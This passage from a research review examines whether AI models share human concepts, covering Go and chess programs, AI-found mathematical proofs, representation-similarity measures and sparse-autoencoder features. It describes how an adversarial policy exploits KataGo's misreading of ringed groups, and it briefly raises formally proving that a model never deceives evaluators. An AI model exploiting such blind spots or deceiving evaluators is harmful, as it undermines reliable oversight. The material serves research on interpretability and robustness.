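The study also found a human concept that AlphaZero appears to lack. In a drawn position, AlphaZero forced the draw immediately. The grandmaster objected that Black could have kept playing at no risk, and a human opponent might well have made a mistake. Players call this approach practical play. AlphaZero learned only from games against itself, so its search assumes an equally strong opponent and rates all moves that lead to a draw equally.

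### Go

The board game Go, in which players place stones to surround territory, offers evidence about both the machine-only and the human-only parts of Kim's picture. Schut and colleagues mention move 37 as a prominent example of machine-unique knowledge. DeepMind's AlphaGo played this move in March 2016, in its second game against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. The move surprised Lee and the commentators. AlphaGo, which had learned partly from human games, estimated that a human would play it about once in 10,000 times.

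Move 37 was a shoulder hit, in which a player places a stone diagonally next to an opponent's stone to press it towards the edge. Go players already had the concept and a name for it, but they usually played shoulder hits closer to the edge of the board and would have expected this one to give away too much territory. As with Qc1, the move looks more like a known idea in an unexpected place than a new concept.

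People have since learned from such programs. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021, and used a superhuman Go program to rate each one. The quality of play had changed little for decades, then rose markedly after AlphaGo. Players also made more moves that nobody had tried before in the same situation, and these new moves became better on average.

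This is a much larger sample than four grandmasters, but it doesn't show what the players learned. Some may have memorised a program's moves without understanding the reasons for them, which would still raise their scores because a program also supplied the ratings. The rise in new moves suggests that players did more than copy well-known sequences. It fits the idea that AlphaGo led them to drop some old assumptions, which they could do without acquiring any new concepts.

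Superhuman Go programs can also misjudge positions that amateurs read correctly. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes an opponent trained to exploit KataGo, one of the strongest programs. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though it lost to human amateurs.

The attack on KataGo depends on one of the first things that Go beginners learn. Connected stones live or die together, and a player captures them by filling every empty point next to them. The opponent lets KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring. A competent amateur can see that the ring is in danger, but KataGo treats it as safe until it is too late to save. A strong amateur on the research team learned the technique and used it to beat superhuman programs consistently without a computer's help.

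KataGo must have something close to the human concept of a group in danger to play so well, but its version apparently fails for groups that form a ring. Hewitt and colleagues expected this kind of difference even where human and machine concepts overlap. A probe trained on ordinary games could detect the concept in KataGo very accurately without revealing the failure. The weakness is also hard to remove. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, a follow-up study from 2024, found that several defences stopped known attacks, but newly trained opponents still beat every defended program.

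### Mathematical proofs found by AI

Mathematics is a different case because a computer can check a proof that nobody understands. A program that checks proofs written in a language such as Lean or Isabelle doesn't need to share any concepts with the system that found the proof or with the mathematicians who want to use it.

In an early example from May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture on the unit distance problem, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that the model used existing tools, though apparently no one had applied them to this problem before. OpenAI said that outside mathematicians had checked the proof and written a companion paper to explain it. Quanta Magazine reports that human mathematicians substantially improved on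 the result within weeks.

The mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood told Scientific American that people had made little progress on the conjecture, probably because they believed it was true. Schut and colleagues explain the grandmasters' mistakes similarly. In both cases, people had the necessary concepts but looked in the wrong place.

The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture shows that people can check a mathematical result without understanding it. The conjecture concerns maps that take several complex numbers and return the same number of outputs, each a polynomial in the inputs. It holds that if such a map can be reversed near every point, it can be reversed as a whole. In July 2026, the AI model Claude Fable helped find a map of three variables for which this is false. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked the counterexample in the proof assistant Isabelle in *Formal Verification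 of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, an entry dated the day of the announcement.

A reader can check the important facts by hand. The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, and because it is never zero, the map is reversible near every point. But the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0), so it is not reversible as a whole.

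None of this explains why the map exists. The determinant could have contained well over a thousand terms that vary with the inputs, and all of them cancel. Terence Tao wrote *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) to make this seem less miraculous. His explanation uses a familiar operation, multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic:

1. A typical cubic has three roots. Any one of them can supply the linear factor, with the other two supplying the quadratic, so three different pairs of factors give the same cubic. Multiplication therefore can't be reversed as a whole.
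2. Now suppose the linear factor's root is different from both of the quadratic's roots. A small change to the cubic moves the roots only slightly, so one can still tell which root belongs to which factor. Once a further condition fixes the scale of the factors, multiplication can be reversed near every such pair.
3. The pairs of factors form a space with too many dimensions. Tao restricts attention to a three-dimensional slice that keeps both properties. For one kind of slice, a polynomial change of variables turns it into ordinary three-dimensional complex space, and multiplication becomes the map that Fable helped find.

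Tao verifies the last step with a calculation but says that he lacks a "completely satisfactory geometric explanation" for it. The rest relies on ideas that mathematicians have used for centuries. This shows that people could fit a strange-looking result into concepts they already had, and most of this work took about a day. It doesn't show that Fable reached the map by the same route, since Tao was drawing on explanations that people had worked out afterwards.

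Other proofs have needed more work. The Komlós conjecture says that, given any number of vectors of length at most 1 in any number of dimensions, one can assign each a plus or minus sign so that every coordinate of the sum stays below a fixed constant in absolute value. *Proving the Komlós conjecture slowly* (2026) describes a first proof, involving an AI research agent called Odin, that relied on heavy technical machinery. Mathematicians later found that they could drop much of this machinery if they did not need the best possible constant. Karingula and Lovett then found an elementary proof. The theorem therefore did not require difficult concepts, even though its first proof was difficult.

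OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in October 2026 is the strongest candidate for an unfamiliar idea. The conjecture is about satisfying many constraints at once. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) explains that this can be extremely hard even when a poor approximation is acceptable. The proof came with a version that Lean can check. A day after the release, Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that apparently no human had yet understood the proof, or almost any of the others released with it.

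Proofs in this area often rely on a code that turns a short message into a much longer one, so that checking a few positions can detect cheating. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, told Aaronson that the AI had invented a "completely new bizarre code with a noise test". She would have expected one of two other codes, and she thought a proof with a more natural code might still exist. She also found the paper impossible to read without help from AI, so some of what she called "alien craziness" may be due to bad writing.

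*What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) looked for new ideas more systematically, in 38 of the 372 groups of results that OpenAI released. An AI system read each proof, picked out the devices that made it work and compared them with earlier mathematics. The survey rates the Unique Games code as new, though the code's purpose is to make an existing theorem applicable. Other proofs commonly applied an established method in a new setting, such as one that used a 1983 theorem about maps to settle a famous question about an infinite group. The survey found no new foundational theory. Its ratings are provisional, since they come from AI readings and incomplete searches of the literature, and it covers mainly famous problems.

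Xie reports using one of the new devices, a lemma from a proof about simple circuits, to obtain a result about deeper ones. This resembles Schut and colleagues' test for a concept, which was whether someone else could learn it and apply it to a new case.

Safety claims are harder to state formally than mathematical theorems. *On Rare Nonresonant Regions and Subdiffusive Transport* (2026), a physics paper, notes that a checker can give very strong assurance that a formal theorem follows from its formal assumptions. It cannot guarantee that the formal version matches what people meant. In mathematics this gap is usually small, because mathematicians already have precise definitions of words like "polynomial". To prove that a model never deceives its evaluators, someone would first have to write a formal definition of "deceive", and the checker would not detect a bad definition.

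## Do similarity scores show convergence?

In 2026, several research groups reexamined the measurements behind the claims of convergence. A similarity score can rise because two models have more in common, but also because the models are larger, because a researcher compared more of their layers, or because the test items were few and very different from one another.

### Why unrelated models score above zero

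Centred kernel alignment (CKA), the measure that Huh and colleagues tried first, takes each model's table of inner products and shifts the entries so that every row and column averages zero. For the resulting tables K_A and K_B,

CKA = Σ K_A(i, j) × K_B(i, j) / (‖K_A‖ × ‖K_B‖)

The sum covers every pair of items i and j, and ‖K_A‖ is the square root of the sum of K_A's squared entries. CKA is much like a correlation between the tables, and it equals 1 if one is a positive multiple of the other.

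Ideally, two unrelated models would score 0. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that they score higher, and that the error grows with a model's width, the number of entries in its vectors. The error comes from the diagonal of each table, which holds every item's similarity to itself. In a space with many dimensions, unrelated items are nearly at right angles, so their inner products are small and the diagonal dominates. This makes the two tables look alike whatever the models have learned. For n items and vectors of width d, the chance level of CKA grows roughly in proportion to d/n. CKA still rose with width when Gröger and colleagues fed the same inputs into unrelated random networks.

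The chance level of the neighbour score doesn't depend on width. If an item's k neighbours in each of two unrelated models are drawn from the other n − 1 items, a neighbour on one list has a k/(n − 1) probability of being on the other.

Comparing models with more layers can also raise the best similarity score by chance. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best score, as Huh and colleagues did for vision and language models. Two 12-layer models give 144 comparisons, and two 40-layer models give 1,600. If the chance scores were independent and followed a bell curve, the best of 144 would typically be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 1,600 about 3.4. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, which reduces this increase but doesn't eliminate it. More capable models also tend to be wider and deeper, so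 the effects of width and depth can both look like convergence.

### Shuffling the pairs

One can measure the chance level directly by shuffling. Suppose the items are photographs with captions. A researcher reassigns the captions to the photographs at random and computes the score again. Each model's own representations stay the same, so any similarity that remains is due to chance. EPFL's *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, a summary page by the same group, gives a procedure with four steps:

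1. Choose an acceptable rate of false alarms, such as 5%.
2. Shuffle the pairs many times (the experiments used 200 to 500 shuffles) and compute the score each time.
3. Sort the real score and the shuffled ones together, and find the threshold t that only the top 5% exceed.
4. Rescale the real score s to (s − t) / (1 − t), or to 0 if it is below the threshold.

A perfect score is still 1 after this calibration, and a score no better than chance becomes 0. If the researcher reports the score for the best pair of layers, each shuffle has to repeat the search for the best pair, so that the threshold accounts for how much searching raises the score by chance.

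*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact formula for the average CKA after shuffling: √(D_A × D_B) / (n − 1). Here n is the number of items, and D is a model's effective dimension, roughly the number of directions in which its representations vary substantially. With 1,024 items, two models with an effective dimension of 100 would score 100/1,023, or about 0.10, by chance, and two with an effective dimension of 500 would score about 0.49. The neighbour score for k = 10 would average about 0.01 in both cases.

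The following example uses invented raw scores to show how calibration can change a conclusion:

| | Smaller models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Effective dimension | 100 | 500 |
| Raw CKA | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Threshold for CKA | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Calibrated CKA | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Raw neighbour score | 0.100 | 0.130 |
| Threshold for neighbour score | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| Calibrated neighbour score | 0.089 | 0.119 |

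By raw CKA, the larger models are much more similar to each other than the smaller ones are. After calibration, they are less similar. Calibration barely changes the neighbour scores, and the larger models still score higher.

### The Aristotelian hypothesis

Gröger and colleagues then repeated the comparison on the same 1,024 Wikipedia images and captions, using 12 language models and 17 vision models, for a total of 204 pairs. For each measure, they calculated the correlation between the score and the language model's ability. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rise exactly in step.

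| Measure | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA (the version above) | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a correction for the diagonal | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Neighbour score, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour score, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The calibration weakens the evidence that the overall structures of vision and language models become more similar as the models improve, though a correlation of 0.45 is not negligible. It does not show that those structures are unrelated, because all 204 pairs still scored above chance on both kinds of measure.

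Another test used a version of CKA that counts only items very close to each other and is sensitive to their exact distances. Its raw scores were close to 1 but fell to about 0 after calibration. The models agreed on which items were neighbours but not on how close the neighbours were. Similarly, CKA between video and language models showed no trend after calibration, while the neighbour score rose with ability if the video model was large enough.

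Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an Aristotelian representation hypothesis, which they present as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis. It holds that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods, meaning which items are represented close to which others. This is a weaker condition than sharing an overall structure, because two models can have identical neighbourhoods and still differ in overall structure.

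### What happens with millions of items

The Aristotelian hypothesis still depends on 1,024 images and captions. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) kept these as the test items but looked for their neighbours in much larger collections. When the collection grew from the original 1,024 items to 15 million, the neighbour score between a vision model (DINOv2) and a language model (OpenLLaMA) fell from 0.135 to 0.008 for k = 10, and from 0.058 to 0.001 for k = 1. A score of 0.008 for k = 10 means about one shared neighbour for every 12 test items.

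Koepke and colleagues illustrate the reason with a photograph of a car. In a small collection, both models may pick the only other car as the nearest neighbour. In a large one, they can make different but reasonable choices: the vision model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model can find a caption that names the same make of car. Many of the matches that remained in the larger collections were near-duplicates the researchers had failed to remove.

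A score of 0.008 is still thousands of times higher than chance, because random lists of ten neighbours from 15 million items would almost never overlap. Koepke and colleagues reply that chance is the wrong comparison, because two models with the same representation would agree at every level of detail. A score far above chance shows only that the models share something.

They also found that the score does not have to fall sharply in large collections. As the collection grew to a million items, the score for k = 1 stayed between 0.59 and 0.62 for two OpenLLaMA models of different sizes, and between 0.35 and 0.45 for two DINOv2 models. The score between vision and language models fell about fiftyfold. This fall persisted when the researchers tried other models, searched for the best layers again at each size, and replaced the captions with descriptions of about 500 words.

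The link between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models also weakened. With a million items and k = 10, language models that predicted text better were no longer clearly more similar to DINOv2. Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models, including recent ones, on the original 1,024 items. When they measured ability with four tests of reasoning and knowledge, the newer models' similarity to DINOv2 levelled off instead of continuing to rise. The upward trend partly continued when they used next-word prediction and everyday common sense, which are closer to what language models learn in training. The vision models in these comparisons did not improve along with the language models, so an older vision model may have limited how similar the pairs could become.

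Another result from Koepke and colleagues is more a reason to doubt the score than the hypothesis. Huh and colleagues' test data had one caption per image, but an image can have many captions. When Koepke and colleagues added up to 11 captions per image, the neighbour score fell. A caption's nearest neighbours might now be other captions of the same image, while an image's neighbours were still different images, and this can lower the score without any change in what the models represent.

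### Is the surviving similarity coarse?

Koepke and colleagues argue that the "local" similarity in Gröger and colleagues' study is coarse, because ten neighbours among 1,024 items are the nearest 1%. If a collection of that size contains about ten dogs, two models can agree on a dog's neighbours just by recognising dogs. If a collection of a million contains 10,000 dogs, the models have to agree on which ten are most like that dog. On their reading, the neighbour score that remained after calibration and the CKA trend that did not both reflected the same overlap in broad categories.

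However, when Koepke and colleagues let k grow with the collection, so that it always covered the nearest 1%, the score stayed stable up to 15 million items, and stronger language models were again more similar to vision models. At that level of detail, the original result therefore holds in much larger collections and was not an accident of a small sample. They accept this but think that overlapping internet data would be enough to produce it.

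Shi and colleagues tested how collection size affects the neighbour score, using sets of 256 to 16,384 photographs from the COCO dataset. For k = 10, the typical score between vision and language models fell from 0.091 in the smallest set to 0.0085 in the largest. They attribute at least part of the fall to the finer scale of the comparison, since the tenth neighbour is closer in a larger collection. But over the same range, scores between different vision models fell by only a little over half, and scores between copies of one language model trained from different random starting points hardly changed. Vision and language models therefore differ more at fine scales than these other pairs do.

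Longer captions raise the similarity scores between vision and language models, but only up to a certain length. Koepke and colleagues used images from ImageNet, which are sorted into 1,000 categories, with captions written by Google's Gemini. They ranked all pairs of images by distance in each model, then correlated the rankings between models. Two vision models typically scored between 0.82 and 0.95. Scores between vision and language models were only 51% to 58% as high, and they stopped improving once the captions reached 100 to 250 words, so missing description can't be the whole explanation for the gap. The gap was smaller by CKA, a measure that gives most weight to the few directions with the most variation. By that measure, scores between vision and language models were 83% to 92% as high as those between two vision models.

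The correlation between vision and language models was 0.75 when the researchers kept only the three main directions of variation in each model, and it fell to 0.55 as they added the rest. Models of the same kind ordered the additional directions consistently, so those directions were not just noise.

Koepke and colleagues compare this to the *Umwelt*, the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's term for the world as a particular animal perceives it. A tick senses differences in temperature and a bat senses echoes, and their worlds overlap only in part. On this view, vision and language models agree on broad categories but arrange the details differently. A similarity score then measures how well one model's arrangement translates into another's, and a rising score need not mean that both are converging on a common form.

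One of their results fits this picture less well. Within a single ImageNet category, the correlation between vision and language models reached 77% to 85% of the correlation between vision models, a higher percentage than for all images together. Some fine distinctions therefore seem to carry over from images to text, at least when the text is very detailed. Gemini generated the captions from the images, so they probably contain more visual detail than people usually write down.

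### Attempts to reconcile the results

Two papers from autumn 2026 argue that the studies disagree partly because they measured different things. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, from September, points out that Gröger and colleagues changed two things when they moved from CKA to the neighbour score. They went from comparing items across the whole collection to comparing only nearby ones, and from using exact similarities to ignoring how near those items are.

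To separate these differences, the paper adds a measure that covers the whole collection but ignores distances. It links all the items in each model into a single tree with the smallest possible total length. The score is the share of links that appear in both trees. Across the same 204 pairs of models, this score rose with ability after calibration, much as the neighbour score did.

The researchers then made both measures sensitive to distance, so that a shared link or neighbour counted for less if the two models disagreed about how far apart the items were. At one intermediate setting, a 20% disagreement reduced a match to about a sixth of its value. The neighbour score fell to 39% of its original level and the tree score to 35%. The rise with model size also flattened, which is more informative than the lower scores because a stricter test would lower them anyway. The paper concludes that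 models converge on which items are related, both nearby and across the whole collection, but much less on distances.

Shi and colleagues question how much the tree score adds to the neighbour score. The tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88% of the links that the vision and language models shared. The tree score therefore mostly repeats the neighbour score for k = 1. The remaining links matched more often than chance in nearly all model pairs, but they did not establish a trend with model size.

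Their own proposal, from October, arranges the tests of similarity by strength. Four of them form a sequence from strongest to weakest:

1. The models agree on every distance.
2. They agree on the order of all distances, from the closest pair of items to the farthest.
3. They agree, for each item, on the order of the other items by distance.
4. They agree on each item's k nearest neighbours.

Passing one test guarantees passing those below it, but not those above. CKA depends on more than the order of distances, so two models could pass the second test and still have a low CKA. Passing the second test guarantees agreement on the tree score, but passing the third does not. Shi and colleagues call the arrangement a lattice because some tests are not comparable in strength. Huh and colleagues' mathematical argument implies agreement on the strongest test, but most of their evidence comes from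 some of the weakest.

The lattice leaves open the possibility that models share the order of distances and differ only in how they stretch them. Shi and colleagues tested this in 136 pairs of vision and language models. Once they had allowed for a change of scale and offset, letting the distances stretch in any way that preserved their order explained at most about 0.1% more of the difference. The models therefore also differ in how they order the distances.

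Shi and colleagues also found a problem with the calibration itself. The best score for two models may come from one pair of layers, while the threshold mostly depends on whichever layers have the highest chance level. If that level grows quickly with model size, calibration can remove a real trend. They tested this by calculating how CKA changed with size in four families of language models, where 1 means a steady rise and −1 a steady fall:

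| Family | Trend before calibration | Trend after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When they instead compared fixed layers, either in the middle or at the end of each model, the calibrated trend kept its original direction in all four families. They conclude that whether the overall structure converges is still an open question.

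The two groups' results for CKA with a diagonal correction are harder to reconcile. Shi and colleagues found that calibration changed the trend within each model family by at most 0.06, whereas Gröger and colleagues found that it reduced the correlation across all their models from 0.65 to −0.01. Part of the difference may arise because Shi and colleagues compared models within families rather than all together. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA families also had only three sizes each, too few for a statistically reliable trend.

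Even the neighbour score can depend on small technical choices. Before comparing vectors, Huh and colleagues limited extreme values and then scaled every vector to the same length. When Shi and colleagues did not limit extreme values for the middle layers of BLOOMZ models, the trend in the neighbour score changed from 0.84 to −0.92, and the trend in CKA from 0.70 to −1.00. This result from one model family does not overturn the results for the others, but it shows that a published trend can reverse without any change to the models.

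### Shared attributes as an explanation

None of these comparisons explains why models would share neighbours but not distances. In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (May 2026), Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy suggest an explanation in which each object has a small set of attributes that is the same for every model. A model gives each attribute its own direction and weight, and represents the object as the weighted sum of these directions, plus some noise.

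Suppose a dog and a cat each have the attributes "animal", "furry" and "pet". A wolf has "animal" and "furry", a goldfish has "animal" and "pet", and a jellyfish has only "animal". If the attributes' directions are at right angles, the similarity of two objects is the sum of the squared weights of the attributes they share. One model gives "furry" a weight of 2 and the other two attributes a weight of 1. Another model gives "pet" a weight of 2 and the other two attributes a weight of 1.

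| Compared with the dog | Model that stresses "furry" | Model that stresses "pet" |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 6 | 6 |
| Wolf | 5 | 2 |
| Goldfish | 2 | 5 |
| Jellyfish | 1 | 1 |

The cat comes first and the jellyfish last in both models, but the wolf and the goldfish swap places. Objects that share most of their attributes stay close under almost any weights, while finer comparisons depend on the model. Bangachev and colleagues prove a general version of this when the noise is small and the directions are nearly perpendicular.

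They tested the idea on 30 sets of representations from text, image and combined models. For each set, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each representation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. The neighbour scores between these features were usually higher than those between the original representations, especially when one model used images and the other text. One would expect this if the models share attributes but encode them differently.

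Noise should be greater for things a model has rarely seen. Bangachev and colleagues compared language models with text-embedding models on common English words and found higher neighbour scores for more frequent words. The pattern remained when they used only words that every model treats as a single unit, or only words of one part of speech. The models had at most 4 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest current ones.

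They also explain the effect of width differently. A wider model has more room to keep its attribute directions at right angles, which reduces interference between them and could make models more similar beyond what chance produces. Both explanations may be partly right. Shuffling the pairs removes chance similarity, but width could also help a model represent attributes more cleanly.

### Broad categories and fine distinctions

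The evidence supports the claim that models share broad categories. Vision and language models both tend to group dogs with dogs and cars with cars, and this holds after calibration and in collections of millions of items. There is much less evidence that they share fine distinctions, which matter most for safety vocabulary. In a collection of 1,024 varied texts, a lie, a bluff, a joke and an honest mistake could easily all be neighbours, so two models could have a high neighbour score and still distinguish lies from mistakes differently.

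Similarity between language models is much stronger. In Koepke and colleagues' tests, six language models from different families ordered the captions within each category almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. This is encouraging for evaluators, who mostly work with language models and want a concept found in one to carry over to another. But shared training text could explain this result. The similarity between vision and language models, which is harder to explain that way, mostly disappears at fine scales.

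## Do separately trained models learn the same features?

An evaluator who has found a useful feature in one model wants to know whether another model has it too. Whole-space similarity scores can't show this, because two models can group texts in similar ways without sharing any particular feature. Universality is the claim that separately trained models learn the same features and circuits (groups of connected features that carry out a computation).

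### From curve detectors to universal neurons

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four copies of one image-recognition network from different random starting points. All four classified about 59% of test images correctly. The researchers matched each unit in one network with the unit in another whose activity correlated most closely with it across the test images. In the first layer, the best pairs had correlations near 1 and the worst about 0.3. The networks had learned some of the same features, but others seemed to exist in only one network.

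Some of these mismatches may be less serious than they look. Li and colleagues suggest that one network might use six units to represent human faces while another uses five. Matching the units one to one would leave one of the six without a partner, even though both networks represent the same range of faces. They found that groups of units in different networks often covered the same subspace (a smaller space within the full representation space) but divided it along different directions.

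In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues made three speculative claims about neural networks, including universality, the idea that different models learn similar features. Researchers had found curve detectors, which respond to curves at a particular angle, in more than one vision model. But a few recurring examples can't show how common universal features are. In 2023, researchers identified "Rosetta neurons", units that recur across many vision models. The same year, Bilal Chughtai and colleagues reported mixed evidence for universality from small networks trained on group operations, a generalised form of arithmetic.

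In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) measured how many neurons are universal, meaning that they have counterparts in other models that are active on the same tokens (words or pieces of words). To make universality as easy as possible to find, they ran 100 million tokens through five GPT-2 models with the same design and training data but different random starting points. A neuron counted as universal if its correlation with its best match in each other model, averaged across those models, was more than 0.5 above a baseline that used random mixtures of neurons. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in a medium-sized GPT-2 (about 1.3%) met this threshold, compared with about 4.2% in a small GPT-2.

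The universal neurons usually had clear meanings. One was active just after a comma, another in medical text. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) found that over 80% of universal neurons stayed universal at later stages of training, and that removing them made the models' predictions significantly worse.

But a single neuron is often the wrong unit to compare. Most neurons in language models respond to several unrelated things, because a model can spread each feature over many neurons and so represent more features than it has neurons. Two models could therefore share a feature without having any matching neurons.

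### How a sparse autoencoder works

Sparse autoencoders, which Bangachev and colleagues used to compare models, can find features that are spread over many neurons. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a model's vector h as a sum of dictionary features in two steps:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The first step, the encoder, produces z, a list of how active each feature is. The function σ sets most of these numbers to zero; in the common TopK design, it keeps only the k largest. The second step, the decoder, multiplies each active feature's direction (a column of W_dec) by its activity and adds the results to get ĥ, a reconstruction of h. Training reduces the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖². Designs without a fixed k also penalise activity, so that few features are active at once.

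Suppose h is (2.2, 1.6) and the dictionary has three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). An activity of 1 for the first and 2 for the third reconstructs h exactly, since 1 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.2, 1.6). So does an activity of 2.2 for the first and 1.6 for the second. Both solutions use two features and have no error, so this vector alone gives no reason to prefer either. Training on millions of vectors rules out many alternatives, but not necessarily all of them.

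Real dictionaries contain thousands or millions of features, many of them quite specific. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, looks at the word "growing" near the start of *Moby-Dick*. In one small dictionary, only four features contributed noticeably. One responds to forms of "grow" and another to words ending in "-ing". The other two are harder to label, but seem to involve first-person writing about the passage of time and verbs about parts of the body.

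### Matching features from two dictionaries

Two dictionaries trained on the same model list their features in different orders, so researchers have to pair up the features before comparing the dictionaries. They usually do this using the cosine similarity between the features' directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. A common threshold for a match is 0.7, an angle of about 45 degrees. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to right angles, so they would almost never meet this threshold by chance.

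The table shows invented cosine similarities between two small dictionaries:

| | B1: percent signs | B2: dates | B3: commas |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1: percent signs | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| A2: months | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| A3: weekdays | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.30 |

The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Here it pairs A1 with B1, A2 with B2 and A3 with B3, for a total of 2.15. The similarity between A3 and B3 is below the 0.7 threshold, so two of the three features count as shared. If several features can have the same partner, A3 can match B2, as A2 does, and all three count as shared. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that the two rules produced almost the same set of matched features.

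Researchers can't directly use cosine similarity to compare features from two different models, so they run the same text through both and pair features that are active on the same tokens.

### Evidence that models share features

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, paired features this way and tested whether the paired features were also arranged alike. One measure finds the combinations of directions that correlate best between two dictionaries and averages those correlations. The score between a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and one of Gemma-2-9B was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for randomly paired features. Another measure, based on the distances between features, gave only 0.195, compared with less than 0.001 for random pairing.

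Groups of related features were often similar too. In two small Pythia models, 24 features for emotions scored 0.83 for similarity, compared with 0.15 when the researchers shuffled the pairs. But features for countries in two Gemma models scored 0.39, compared with 0.17 for shuffled pairs, a difference that could be due to chance.

These scores describe only the features that Lan and colleagues kept. They dropped pairs whose strongest responses were to things like punctuation and blank spaces, pairs with no keyword in common, and pairs in which several features had the same partner. This typically left about 20% of the pairs. They treat the results as evidence of similar subspaces, and never expected whole dictionaries to match. The models in each comparison also used the same tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, and most pairs of models came from the same family.

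Another approach is to train one dictionary for several models. In *One Adapter Pair per Model*, Kim, Mun and Han (2026) converted the representations of four language models into a common space and then trained a single dictionary of 32,768 features, 32 of which could be active at once. For the same input, two models typically shared about 24 of their 32 active features. The overlap was just as high for OLMo, which was not used to train the dictionary.

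*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, September 2026) built one dictionary for four models from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families, each with about a billion parameters. Each model had its own encoder and decoder. The shared dictionary explained an average of 80.3% of the variation in the models' representations, compared with 83.1% for separate dictionaries. When each model selected its 128 active features for a token independently, an average of 59 were active in all four. A typical feature's activity had a correlation of 0.785 between models.

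However, the training method encourages this agreement. It selects the models' active features jointly for about half of the training, and it also rewards features that let one model's activity reconstruct another's representations. Ognev and colleagues therefore left out one model at a time, trained the dictionary on the other three and then fitted an encoder and decoder for the fourth. In one test, they used the first three models to select the active features and the fourth only to set how active each one was. The reconstruction was still 94% to 96% as good as with the fourth model's own dictionary. So the features active in three models can describe most of what a fourth represents for the same text, although the researchers had also trained the fourth model's encoder to be compatible with the others.

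### The same model with different dictionaries

Many researchers hoped that sparse autoencoders would list all the features in a model. In principle, that list could help them check a claim such as "a model will never lie". But the list can be complete only if there is one correct set of features and the method reliably finds it.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of dictionaries on the same model, with the same data in the same order, varying only the random starting point. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched those of the same feature in the other dictionary, with cosine similarities of at least 0.7. The dictionaries shared 30% of their features in Llama 3 8B and 42% in the much smaller Pythia 160M. Even when the researchers trained nine dictionaries on Pythia,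 about 35% of a dictionary's features appeared in none of the others. Agreement was lower for larger dictionaries and higher after longer training.

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, October 2026) instead varied the amount of data, comparing dictionaries trained on 5 million to 50 million tokens with reference dictionaries trained on 500 million. For one common design on Gemma-2-2B, a dictionary trained on 5 million tokens came fairly close to the reference in preserving the model's predictions, but only 2% of its features met the 0.7 threshold. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. A dictionary can therefore need less data to reconstruct a model's representations well than to learn reproducible features.

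Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2 and checked how often each feature reappeared in the other runs. About half reappeared in at least 95% of them, and about 10% reappeared in 5% or fewer.

| Study | Model | Difference between dictionaries | Features that matched at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | random starting point | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | random starting point | 42% |
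| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | random starting point | 75%, averaged over runs |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | 5 million or 500 million tokens | 2% |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | 50 million or 500 million tokens | 29% |

The percentages are not directly comparable. Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions, while the other two studies required the encoder directions to match as well. The studies also used different models, layers and amounts of training data.

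### Is the disagreement in the models or in the tool?

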